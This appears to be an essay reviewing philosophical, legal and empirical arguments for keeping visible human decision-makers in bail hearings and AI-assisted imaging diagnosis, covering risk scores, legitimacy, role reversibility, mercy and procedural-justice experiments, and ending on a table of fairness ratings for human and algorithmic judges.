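# Visible human decision-makers in courts and in AI-assisted diagnosis: when they are appropriate and what makes them legitimate

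## What a visible human decision-maker is, in court and in diagnosis

Judges and doctors increasingly use software to help them decide, but defendants and patients still deal with the judge or doctor. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) named this kind of arrangement "manifest humanity" in their law review article *Strange Loops*. The term means that a human actually takes part in a decision and the person affected can see it.

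At a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, an arrested person comes before a judge, who decides whether that person can go free until the case is over, and on what terms. In some cases the judge has a printout with a computed estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The judge may rely on the estimate or disregard it when ruling.

The other example comes from medicine. A woman has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and her doctor later explains what the images show. Software may have marked a suspicious spot for the specialist who read them, but the patient still hears the results from a doctor and can ask a doctor questions.

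### Humans in the loop, real and apparent

Writers on technology use the phrase "human in the loop" in several ways. Some reserve it for systems that run by themselves in ordinary cases and let a human step in when something has obviously gone wrong. Others include the programmers and designers behind every machine, which means every system has a human in the loop. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use a definition between these two, in which a machine first sorts the cases and a human then has some meaningful influence over what happens in particular cases, up to and including an override, which is a decision to depart from the machine's output. The influence can be modest, such as moving a file up the queue, or greater, such as granting or refusing a benefit.

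The definition excludes coding, product design and preparing training examples for a machine. The paper acknowledges that this work matters. A programmer who sets the weight of a past conviction in a risk formula may affect thousands of defendants, but she never considers any one of them. The paper focuses on the relation between the automated part of a system, the human who can change the outcome and the particular person affected by it.

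The definition leaves two points unsettled. First, the paper sometimes requires a human with "meaningful influence" and sometimes one with ultimate authority, which is a much stronger requirement. A judge could have meaningful influence without ultimate authority. (European data protection law has its own tests for whether human involvement is real.) Second, the definition assumes a machine is involved, yet the paper counts most traditional adjudication as manifest humanity, and many judges decide cases without any software. Such a judge is best understood as the starting point to which a court then adds machines.

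The article's main contribution is to consider whether a human appears to be in the loop, as well as whether one actually is. The answers to these two questions form a table with four cells.

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk at a counter delivers decisions that she has no power to change |
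| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation: a delivery robot seems to find its own way, while a remote worker directs it | Full automation: a lottery picks the winner |

The term "skeuomorphic" comes from design, where a skeuomorph is a feature that an object keeps from an earlier version after the feature has lost its function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. The clerk in the table works at a department of motor vehicles. She tells a driver that his proof of insurance must be on paper, and when he protests, she says she cannot make exceptions. She is a real person, and he can see her, but she decides nothing. The delivery robot was being tested at the University of California, Berkeley, while workers in Colombia sent it directions every five to ten seconds. A lottery suits cases in which people don't want anyone to judge who deserves what.

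The paper acknowledges that the table is a simplification. Humans can be more or less in the loop, and people may notice that a human is present but misjudge what the human does. Both complications arise in courts and hospitals.

The article describes manifest humanity in only two sentences, giving as examples traditional adjudication and automated tools "that serve purely to aid humans with well-established decision-making power", such as imaging in medical diagnosis. It adds that manifest humanity and full automation may each be advisable in some circumstances, and that both can raise concerns about legitimacy, but it mentions the two categories "primarily to set them aside". Manifest humanity returns later only as a goal that some automated systems fall short of. There the article notes that putting a human back is expensive, and that people who agree on doing it will still disagree about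 where in the process the human should sit, what kind of oversight to install and which humans to choose.

They focus on the cells where apparent and actual human involvement differ, and give two reasons why this mismatch matters. First, it hampers individuals who want to contest a decision. The driver at the counter expects that a good argument might move the clerk, but the clerk cannot act on it. With faux automation, users of a social media platform blame an algorithm for removing a post when a human reviewer made the mistake, and full automation might even have prevented it. Second, the mismatch confuses public debate. Citizens cannot judge whether they want machines to make a certain kind of decision if they believe that humans still make it, and they will overrate automation if hidden workers are doing the job.

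When a judge appears to decide a case and really does, there is no mismatch to cause either harm. But the absence of deception is a weak justification, because it leaves open why this judge should have the power, whether a machine would use it better, and whether defendants benefit from having a human present.

### Who does what in a bail decision

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) described the Dane County hearing closely in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* because they ran a randomized trial there. The judge always has an affidavit, a police officer's sworn account of the events that led to the arrest. The defense attorney sometimes tells the judge how long the defendant has lived in the area and whether they have work and family there. The prosecutor sometimes adds details about the arrest or the criminal record. By law the judge must consider the risks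 that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, along with other factors such as ties to the community. Because no court has yet found the defendant guilty, there is broad agreement that only a serious risk justifies jail before trial.

The judge then chooses between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no money down, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. The judge can add conditions such as monitoring or drug testing. The ruling does not fully determine who is released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes data from the same trial, points out that some defendants pay the cash and leave, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

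Before the hearing, staff in the clerk's office search online records and calculate the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment formula that estimates the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss court. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender. It produces two scores from one to six, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A second formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much risk the county tolerates, and recommends signature bond or cash bail. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

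The trial gives some idea of how much discretion the judge had. The clerk's staff gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge's ruling differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% of cases with it. The printout therefore probably changed some rulings, but the judge still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, which makes the judge a human in the loop by any of the definitions above. The defendants could see the judge but did not know whether the judge had a score. The four-cell table does not show this difference in visibility because it covers only the human.

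Ordinary judges do not always appear in person either. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, studied four counties in Utah where a judge makes the first bail decision online from a written file. There is no hearing, and neither the defendant nor any lawyer makes a statement. The judge reads the charges and an officer's account of a paragraph or two, may search the criminal record, and in some cases sees a PSA score. The judge has full power over the decision, and a defendant who knows how the system works knows that a judge made it, but the defendant does not appear before that judge. "Visible" can therefore mean that people meet the decision-maker or only that they know a human decided, and an argument for one kind of visibility may not support the other.

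Tools newer than risk scores reach other parts of a court's work. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, lists many of them in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). Before a hearing, generative AI could help allocate cases and spot claims that raise the same legal question. It could write the minutes of the hearing, and afterwards it could find case law, summarize the parties' submissions and help draft orders. CEPEJ insists throughout that AI output never binds a judge and that everyone keeps effective access to a human judge. In its October 2025 survey, 46% of 33 respondents confirmed that courts used generative AI, mostly for summarizing documents and other editorial help. None mentioned using it to estimate the outcome of a case.

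More than 60% of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). The most common use was legal research, at 30%, followed by document review, at 15.5%, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). These tools do not recommend a ruling in the way the PSA does, but they can still influence one, because a judge who reads a summary instead of the full document does not see what it left out.

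### Who does what in an imaging diagnosis

More people share the work when a diagnosis comes from a scan. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Understanding Your Mammogram Report* tells patients that a technologist takes the images and a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in medical imaging, interprets them and writes a report. The report goes to the patient's own doctor and to her online portal. She may be able to read it before anyone has spoken to her, but the hospital suggests waiting for her doctor's review.

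The person the patient sees is therefore usually not the one who read the image. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) combined two small observational studies and found that radiologists spend about two-thirds of their time performing and interpreting examinations and 0.2% of it communicating with patients. The studies leaned toward academic hospitals, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. At a bail hearing, the same judge listens, decides and faces the defendant. In imaging, the treating doctor sees the patient and decides with her what to do next, relying on a finding from a radiologist whom most patients never meet.

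Software can enter at almost every step. Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, divide an examination into nine stages:

1. A doctor orders the test.
2. Staff arrange approval and billing.
3. Staff schedule the patient.
4. The imaging team chooses the settings, the patient's position and the radiation dose.
5. A technologist acquires the images.
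6. The department puts the images on a radiologist's worklist, with urgent cases first.
7. The radiologist interprets them.
8. The radiologist writes and sends the report.
9. Staff follow up with the patient.

AI tools exist or are in development for all nine stages. The reviewers rated the maturity of the tools at each stage on a nine-level scale from basic research to routine use. Tools for sorting the worklist, interpreting images and writing reports rated highest, at levels six to seven, and those for billing and follow-up rated lowest, at two to three. The tools are thus most advanced at and around the point where the radiologist exercises judgment, although much of the evidence comes from past data from single hospitals.

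The software's role at that point varies a great deal. Langlotz lists tools that mark areas likely to be abnormal, rank possible diagnoses, measure features such as the width of the aorta, or draft the report for a radiologist to check and sign. A radiologist who uses any of these can still look at the image and disagree. He also lists what he calls study delegation, in which software picks out scans that need no human reading. He cites research suggesting that up to half of screening mammograms could be delegated, and he expects resistance to the practice. Delegation does not fit the description of a tool that purely aids a doctor. If a patient got the result of such a scan from her own doctor and assumed that a radiologist had looked at it, the reading of her scan would have moved from manifest to skeuomorphic humanity without any change that she could notice.

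### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues remark that manifest humanity can raise concerns about legitimacy, but they don't define the word, which has two meanings. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate if the people who live under it believe in its authority. Most philosophers use the word for a standard that a regime can fail to meet even if people believe in its authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), some of them, such as John Rawls, tie that standard to the justification of coercive power, and others, such as Joseph Raz, to a right to rule. In what follows, legitimacy is the quality that gives a decision-maker the right to decide and gives others reason to accept the decision. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has this quality.

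People can be wrong to believe that a decision-maker is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) note in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that the public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. They argue that such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they deal with every day, assume computation is objective and often cannot inspect software that a company owns. A visible judge might mislead defendants in the same way, if they trust a ruling because a judge delivered it when the judge merely read out a score. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, most institutions cannot function well unless people believe that those institutions broadly share society's values.

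Legitimacy also differs from doing the job well. Stone and Mittelstadt separate the question of who may hold a power from how that person should use it and for what ends. In their example, Magistrate Smith may set bail conditions and Joe may not. Joe might be the better judge of risk, but that alone would not entitle him to jail anybody. They conclude that accuracy, fairness, expertise and efficiency cannot by themselves make a decision-maker legitimate. Some in the debate over human decision-makers disagree.

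Judges and doctors already have authority, but it may not cover everything that software brings to their decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a power which is already legitimate needs no new justification, but they argue that automation creates a new relation of power when it brings in new parties or changes how the existing ones decide. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state, and it made the judge's own reasoning harder to follow. The PSA may also create a new relation of power, since scientists built it with money from a private foundation, Arnold Ventures, and dozens of American jurisdictions now give it to judges.

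Doctors hold a different kind of power from judges, who act for the state and can lock people up. A patient can normally refuse what a doctor proposes. Stone and Mittelstadt expect different kinds of power to need different justifications, consent in some cases and democratic authorization in others, so an argument that works for courts may not work for medicine.

There are three competing views of what could justify a visible human decision-maker in court or in diagnosis. The first is that a person subject to a serious decision has a claim to a human decision-maker, even if a machine would decide as well or better. The second is based on perceived legitimacy, on the grounds that people accept decisions more readily when they can see a human making them, and that courts and hospitals depend on that acceptance. The third is that a human should be involved only where their involvement improves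 the decisions.

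## The case that people are owed a human decision-maker

Defenders of human judges often point out that people catch mistakes that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expected this defense to weaken as machines improved and looked for a reason to keep human judges even if machines decided every case better. Other writers have also given reasons that don't depend on judges deciding better than machines. If any of these reasons is right, full automation would wrong a defendant even when it reached the same ruling as a judge.

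### Trading places with the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call their idea role reversibility. Whoever judges should be someone who could, in a meaningful sense, end up in the place of the person judged. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. In a democracy people govern themselves, so anyone who decides about others should be open to the same kind of decision.
2. A machine is not open to it. It has no liberty to lose, and no court can jail it.
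3. A machine should therefore not judge people, however accurate it is.

A judge who could have been in the defendant's place has a reason to think "there but for the grace of God". The article's main example is the criminal jury, whose members come from the same public as defendants and return to it after the verdict. The article doesn't claim that juries arose for this reason, only that it explains some of their core features and is among the best reasons to keep them. It adds that courts will be ready for robot judges once they have robot defendants. A review in the online legal journal Jotwell supports the argument on the ground that a robot cannot experience punishment as a human does.

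The argument fits juries better than judges. A bail judge in Dane County is subject to the same criminal law as everyone else, but few judges are ever likely to wait in a cell for a bail hearing. If the legal possibility of being in that position is enough, every human judge qualifies, even one who feels nothing in common with the defendant, but many would not qualify if the chance had to be realistic.

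In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges should meet the role-reversibility requirement but doubts that it applies to machines. He argues that role reversibility is valuable because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end might be to stop officials from being harsh to others and lenient to themselves. A machine does not commit crimes, so it may not need that check. The people who choose and adjust the machine might need it, but they can already be defendants.

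Role reversibility also has little to do with whether the decision-maker is visible. The Utah judges who set bail online from a written file never meet the defendants, but they could still trade places with them.

### A hearing before someone who can be persuaded

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* that courts are distinctive in how they let the parties take part. In his account, people take part in an election by voting, in a contract by bargaining, and in adjudication by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a ruling in their favor.

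Fuller's account of adjudication supports an argument about AI, though he was not writing about it. For him, adjudication gives a person the chance to change the result by offering reasons. That chance is real only if the decision-maker can understand those reasons and might rule differently because of them. A machine that cannot do this cannot adjudicate, so anyone with a right to adjudication has a right to a decision-maker who can consider their reasons in this way.

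Fuller argued that the office of judge follows from the parties' participation, because once people have a right to present proofs and arguments, someone impartial has to weigh them. He was answering the objection that the office matters more than what the parties do, since a litigant may offer no argument, appeal only to the judge's emotions or agree to let the judge throw dice.

The Public Safety Assessment clearly fails Fuller's test, because nothing the defendant says can change its result. The Dane County judge passes, because the judge can listen to the defense attorney and respond. The Utah procedure fails even though a human decides, because it includes no hearing. Fuller's argument is for a hearing, so it supports a human decision-maker only if no machine can hear a case.

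Jeremy Waldron, also a legal philosopher, explains why a hearing might matter apart from its effect on the result. Philosophers usually say the rule of law requires rules that are general, public, clear and laid down in advance. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, Waldron (2011) observed that ordinary people who call for the rule of law tend instead to want legal procedures and the courts that carry them out. His *Are Sovereigns Entitled to the Benefit of International Rule of Law* lists, among the requirements of the rule of law, a chance to present evidence and argument to an impartial adjudicator, above all when official action threatens someone's life, liberty or economic well-being. A published bail formula could meet the philosophers' definition better than most judges do, since it applies the same rule in the same way every time, but it would not give the defendant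 a hearing.

Waldron values procedure because it shows respect. Applying a rule to a person is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has a view of their own and can explain themselves. An official who ignores that view treats the person as a thing to manage. To conclude that the judge must be human, one must also assume that only a human can pay attention to another person's point of view. Waldron was writing about courts rather than machines and did not defend that assumption, so those who use his argument against AI judges have to defend it themselves.

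### Individual justice and mercy

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns instead defends human discretion on the basis of individual justice, by which he means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalizing from other cases. A risk assessment tool can only generalize, because it scores a defendant by the average behavior of people with similar records. Only human judgment can consider the case by itself, so a person who is owed individual justice is owed a human decision-maker who can exercise discretion.

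Two defendants of the same age with the same record get the same PSA scores, even if one of them has just started caring for a sick parent. A judge can take that into account. But judges also generalize from other defendants, as when they expect someone with a steady job to return to court. Individual justice is therefore easier to defend if it means being willing to consider facts that no rule anticipated than if it forbids learning from other cases.

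Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that judges rely on impression and on moral and emotional response as well as logic. He accepts that AI can help them with the mass of documents in a complex fraud case. But AI can't empathize with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", he wrote in June 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He also predicted that people would accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine. Experiments can test this prediction about perceived legitimacy. The legal scholar Gabrielle Appleby, who has studied judges since 2012, took up the subject in October in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

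Solove and Matsumi (2024) likewise hold that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle. They add that automation can change the decision itself. A system that relies on what can be counted leaves out the rest, so its output addresses a narrower question than a human would have considered. But humans are often bad at reviewing a machine's output, so Solove and Matsumi don't conclude that adding a human solves the problem.

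Mercy is the hardest part of judging to reduce to a rule. In a February 2026 lecture summarized in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez said that mercy is by definition undeserved, whereas justice concerns what people deserve. If programmers specified when a machine should be lenient, anyone who met the conditions would qualify for leniency, and the machine would be applying one more rule. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, link this to their earlier argument, since a judge who could have been the defendant is more likely to show mercy. A humane legal system needs mercy, which no one can automate even in principle, so it needs human judges.

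People disagree about whether courts should be merciful. *Mercy in Context*, an article in the Texas Law Review, cites critics including the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality". Others hold that a court contradicts the purpose of criminal justice when it spares someone a punishment they deserve. The article also lists many defenders of mercy, including Martha Nussbaum. People who agree with the critics will see a machine's lack of mercy as an advantage.

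### Huq's reply

Some legal systems already recognize something like a right to a human decision. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, takes this ruling to prevent full automation of bail decisions in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He concludes, however, that none of the usual justifications for a right to a human decision supports it in general.

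Huq argues that, since people design every machine, a right to a human decision has to mean that a human considers the case after the machine has classified the person. He then asks why the timing should matter so much.

Huq argues that participation does not explain why people would be owed a human decision-maker, because the law doesn't place much weight on personal involvement. Most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer, and those who represent themselves have to follow strict formalities they may not understand. Officials also don't always give reasons. The US Supreme Court turns away appeals without explanation, and trial judges overrule objections with a single word. Huq points out that Fuller himself did not think adjudication necessarily requires judges to give reasons for their rulings.

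Huq also questions whether a human decision-maker shows more respect. In a busy criminal court or welfare office, a stranger may go through someone's failings in public, form a dislike of them and decide their case within minutes. He suggests that welfare applicants, who often face stigma, might find an automated process less humiliating, since a machine doesn't despise anyone. He writes that the wish for a human might be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that later generations may not share it.

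Huq argues that mercy is discretionary, so no one has a right to it, and the hope of receiving it cannot be the basis for a right to a human decision. But a convicted person who has no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask for one and to have someone consider the request. Similarly, a defendant could have a claim to a judge who is capable of mercy without having a claim to mercy.

But the discretion that allows mercy also lets sentences vary from judge to judge. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula for calculating sentences, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Huq admits that disparities alone do not prove a system is flawed. A defender of mercy could say that some of the new variation came from judges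 fitting the sentence to the person. Huq doubts this explanation, and the racial disparities give him some reason to doubt it.

Huq is more sympathetic to people who could correct a machine's mistake if someone listened. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only when a conscientious employee looked into it. But Huq argues that we have to count the mistakes human reviewers add as well as those they fix. People with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades their children deserved and persuading fallible reviewers to raise them. If a machine lacks information that matters, he would rather improve its data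 for everyone than correct its decisions one complaint at a time.

Huq answers the argument from individual justice by distinguishing predictions from findings about the past. He borrows an example about a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she can see it. Both beliefs may be reasonable, but only the friend's depends on the screen's color at that moment. Huq accepts that this difference can matter when a court blames someone for a past act. If courts convicted people because others like them are usually guilty, people would have less reason to obey the law, since obeying it would not protect them from conviction. Bail, by contrast, depends partly on what a defendant will do next. Nobody can observe that, so a judge and a formula both have to predict it from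 what usually happens.

The distinction shows that the demand for individual evidence is strongest at trial and weaker at the bail hearing, where courts use risk assessment tools. It does not remove every objection. A bail decision can jail someone who is legally innocent, and some people think the state owes such a person more than a prediction that is accurate on average.

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. It should also satisfy legal requirements of due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. The right would guarantee a sound system but not a correct result in each case, just as a criminal defendant's right to proof beyond a reasonable doubt does not guarantee that the court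 never errs. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates the idea as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Huq's argument has a gap on legitimacy. In a footnote, he discusses the claim that a state has moral authority over its citizens only if they can personally take part in its decisions about them. He says he may not have a complete response. He offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate and simply does not find the claim compelling. But someone who follows Fuller and Waldron could hold this view, and evidence about error rates or current legal practice would not refute it. Huq also thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, including those in many civil and criminal trials. His disagreement with the defenders of human judges is therefore mostly about predictions, such as those used in bail decisions,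 and routine decisions, such as who qualifies for welfare.

### Whether machines can reason about law

Huq's exception for ethical decisions depended on the technology of the time. In 2020 he was writing about tools that sort people into categories, and he saw no reason to think they could make moral judgments in the foreseeable future. Language models can now read both sides' submissions, identify the weakest point in each, write a reasoned ruling and revise it when a party raises a new fact. At least one company has built an arbitration service in which the software decides the dispute and writes the opinion.

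In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the human judges, but precedent did not. The opposite was true of GPT-4o, and the researchers could not get it to behave like the human judges by changing its instructions. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

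GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges did, which makes it hard to argue that machines cannot follow the law. The result also gives some support to Sumption's view that a machine lacks a judge's emotional response. It is less clear whether this response is desirable, because the sympathetic details had no bearing on the legal question and an observer could describe the judges as humane or biased.

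Another objection accepts that a machine can write a good opinion but questions how it reached its decision. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues against AI judges by distinguishing correlative from causal reasoning. A model might reach the right ruling because certain words tend to go with certain outcomes, rather than because of the legal reasons. On this view, a party who offers the machine an argument is only changing its input. A similar doubt applies to human judges. Huq notes that nobody can inspect a judge's thought process either, and that the best judges often cannot say why they succeed. People infer that judges respond to reasons from what judges say and do. The same kind of evidence now exists for models, although it may be less reliable because they learned to write by imitating people.

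Fuller's argument is therefore a weaker defense of human judges than it was when the alternative was a formula. A defendant might have a better chance of being heard by a model that considers every point than by a Utah judge who hears from no one. Role reversibility does not have this problem, because it requires a judge who could be in the defendant's position, and a model cannot go to jail even if it reasons about law better than any judge.

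### Whether the claim extends to diagnosis

All these arguments concern people who exercise authority over others. A judge who orders cash bail changes what the defendant is free to do, and the state will enforce the order. A radiologist who reports a tumor makes a factual claim, which is true or false regardless of who wrote it. The patient then chooses, with her doctor, whether to have treatment.

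Most of the arguments fail when applied to a statement of fact, such as a diagnosis. That a radiologist may one day have cancer herself is no reason to prefer her reading to a machine's more accurate one. A patient can describe her symptoms as evidence, but she doesn't argue for a favorable diagnosis, and a good radiologist wouldn't be swayed if she did. Doctors learn what a suspicious spot means from other patients' scans, so generalizing from those scans does the patient no injustice. And a radiologist who kept quiet about a tumor out of mercy would be deceiving the patient.

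Waldron's point about respect still applies to the choice of treatment. Two women with the same cancer may disagree about how much pain or risk is worth a few more years of life, and a doctor who ignored this would fail to respect them. Each patient therefore has a strong claim to a conversation with someone who will listen to her and answer her questions, but this does not give her a claim to have a human read her scan.

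Some medical findings do carry authority, though. A psychiatrist's assessment can help keep a patient in hospital against his will. A doctor's report can determine whether someone receives disability benefits. The person affected may want to dispute such a finding, and may need to be heard before it takes effect, much as a defendant does. In these cases, the arguments for having a human judge also support having a human doctor make the finding.

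Even an ordinary screening result involves a value judgment. Someone has to decide how suspicious a spot must look before the clinic calls a woman back for more tests. With a low threshold, the clinic finds more cancers but frightens more healthy women. Yet a health service can set the threshold in advance for all its patients. The people who set it should have to defend their choice in public, but they can still let a machine apply it to each scan.

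Bail decisions divide in a similar way. A PSA score, like a radiologist's finding, is a factual estimate that can be more or less accurate. Whether a given risk justifies jailing someone who may be innocent is a question about the use of power. The arguments in this section support a defendant's claim to have a judge answer that question, but not to have the judge estimate the risk without help. The second formula in Dane County, which produces the recommendation, is harder to classify because it includes the county's tolerance for risk, which is part of what the judge is supposed to decide.

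### Who decides and who delivers the news

In March 2019 an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, to a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. That night a robot with a video screen rolled into his room in intensive care. A doctor on the screen told him that he would probably die within days. His granddaughter, who filmed the conversation, had to repeat some of it because he had trouble hearing. He died two days after he arrived. The hospital said that doctors had already seen him in person and that the video visit had played no part in the initial diagnosis. It apologized for falling short of the family's expectations.

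His daughter told the Associated Press that news like this should come from a human being and not a machine. A doctor did deliver the news, speaking live by video with their face visible to the family, and no software had made the diagnosis, so this was manifest humanity by the definitions used here. The family already knew that he was dying and did not dispute the prognosis. They objected to hearing it through a screen, from someone who could not sit beside him or notice that he had missed a sentence.

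Their complaint was therefore about how the news was delivered. They already had a human decision-maker, so requiring one would not have addressed it. If software had read Quintana's scans and a doctor had then sat down at his bedside, explained the results and stayed to talk about what he wanted for his last days, the family might have had what they asked for.

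## The case that seeing a human makes decisions acceptable

Social psychologists have studied reactions like that of Quintana's family since the 1970s, in courts and other institutions. They find that people care how an authority reaches a decision as well as whether it favors them, and accept an unwelcome result more readily if they think the procedure was fair. If people also think a human judge is fairer than a machine, a court that needs the public's cooperation has a practical reason to keep its human judges visible.

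Unlike the argument from role reversibility, this one applies only to judges people can see, because a hidden judge reassures nobody. It also rests on claims about what people think, so experiments can test much of it.

### Voice and reasons

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker reported early laboratory experiments comparing adversarial trials, in which each side presents its own evidence, with inquisitorial ones, in which an official investigates. Participants tended to find the adversarial procedure fairer even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker argued that people who let a judge decide still want to control the evidence so that they can influence the result.

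Influence over the decision only partly explains why people find a procedure fairer when they can speak. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and a goal to meet. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer affect the goal, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. People seem to take an invitation to speak as a sign of respect. The experiment shows only that people notice this respect, so it doesn't establish Waldron's claim that they are owed it.

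Having a say helps only if people feel that someone listened, according to research reviewed in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). One study found that speaking with little hope of influencing the decision made a procedure seem less fair. Giving reasons also makes a decision seem fairer. Losers want reasons more than winners do, and they are more likely to accept an explanation that seems sincere and addresses the specifics of their case.

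For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed about 1,600 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. Fair treatment mattered more than a favorable result. But Tyler relied on people's own reports of their obedience, and someone who already trusts the police may remember an encounter as fairer than it was. The officials were also all human, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a machine.

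### Justice that people can see

Judges reached a similar conclusion about appearances long before psychologists did. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), English magistrates had convicted a motorcyclist, McCarthy, of dangerous driving after a collision. Their acting clerk belonged to the law firm representing the other side in a claim for damages against McCarthy, and he left the courtroom with them when they went to consider their verdict. The magistrates swore that they had not consulted him and that he had said nothing about the case. The High Court quashed the conviction anyway, and Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, wrote that justice should "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

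The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Caperton v. Massey* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent $3 million to help elect a new justice to the state's highest court. That justice refused to step aside and joined the 3–2 majority that overturned the award. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution required him to step aside. A serious risk of bias was enough, so the Court did not decide whether he was actually biased.

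In both cases, the higher court set aside a decision that might have been fair because it looked unfair. Both courts treated public confidence as something they must protect, which seems to favor a judge whom people can see. But they required the appearance of justice in addition to justice itself, and neither approved an unfair decision because it looked fair.

The legal tests also don't depend on opinion polls. English courts now ask what a fair-minded observer informed of the relevant facts would think, whereas people can perceive a decision as legitimate without knowing those facts.

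### Human and machine judges compared

Chen and colleagues tested whether Americans think human judges are fairer than algorithms. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people to match the US population in age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one of three stories about a man. In the first, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said had arrived with a smudged lens. In the second, police had found four pounds of marijuana in his car and he was asking for bail. In the third, he had waved a gun at a bank teller during a robbery, she had died of a heart attack, and he was waiting to be sentenced for manslaughter. The decision always went against him, with no refund, no bail or the longest possible sentence.

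The researchers also varied whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether Smith had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was interpretable. Interpretable reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could check, while the alternative was too complex to describe in simple terms. This 3×2×2×2 design produced 24 versions of the story, all of which described the decision-maker as highly competent. At a hearing before the algorithm, Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

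In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The average effects on the fairness rating were very similar:

| Change to the procedure | Refund, bail and sentencing (2020) | Bail only (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Smith has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The reasoning is interpretable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

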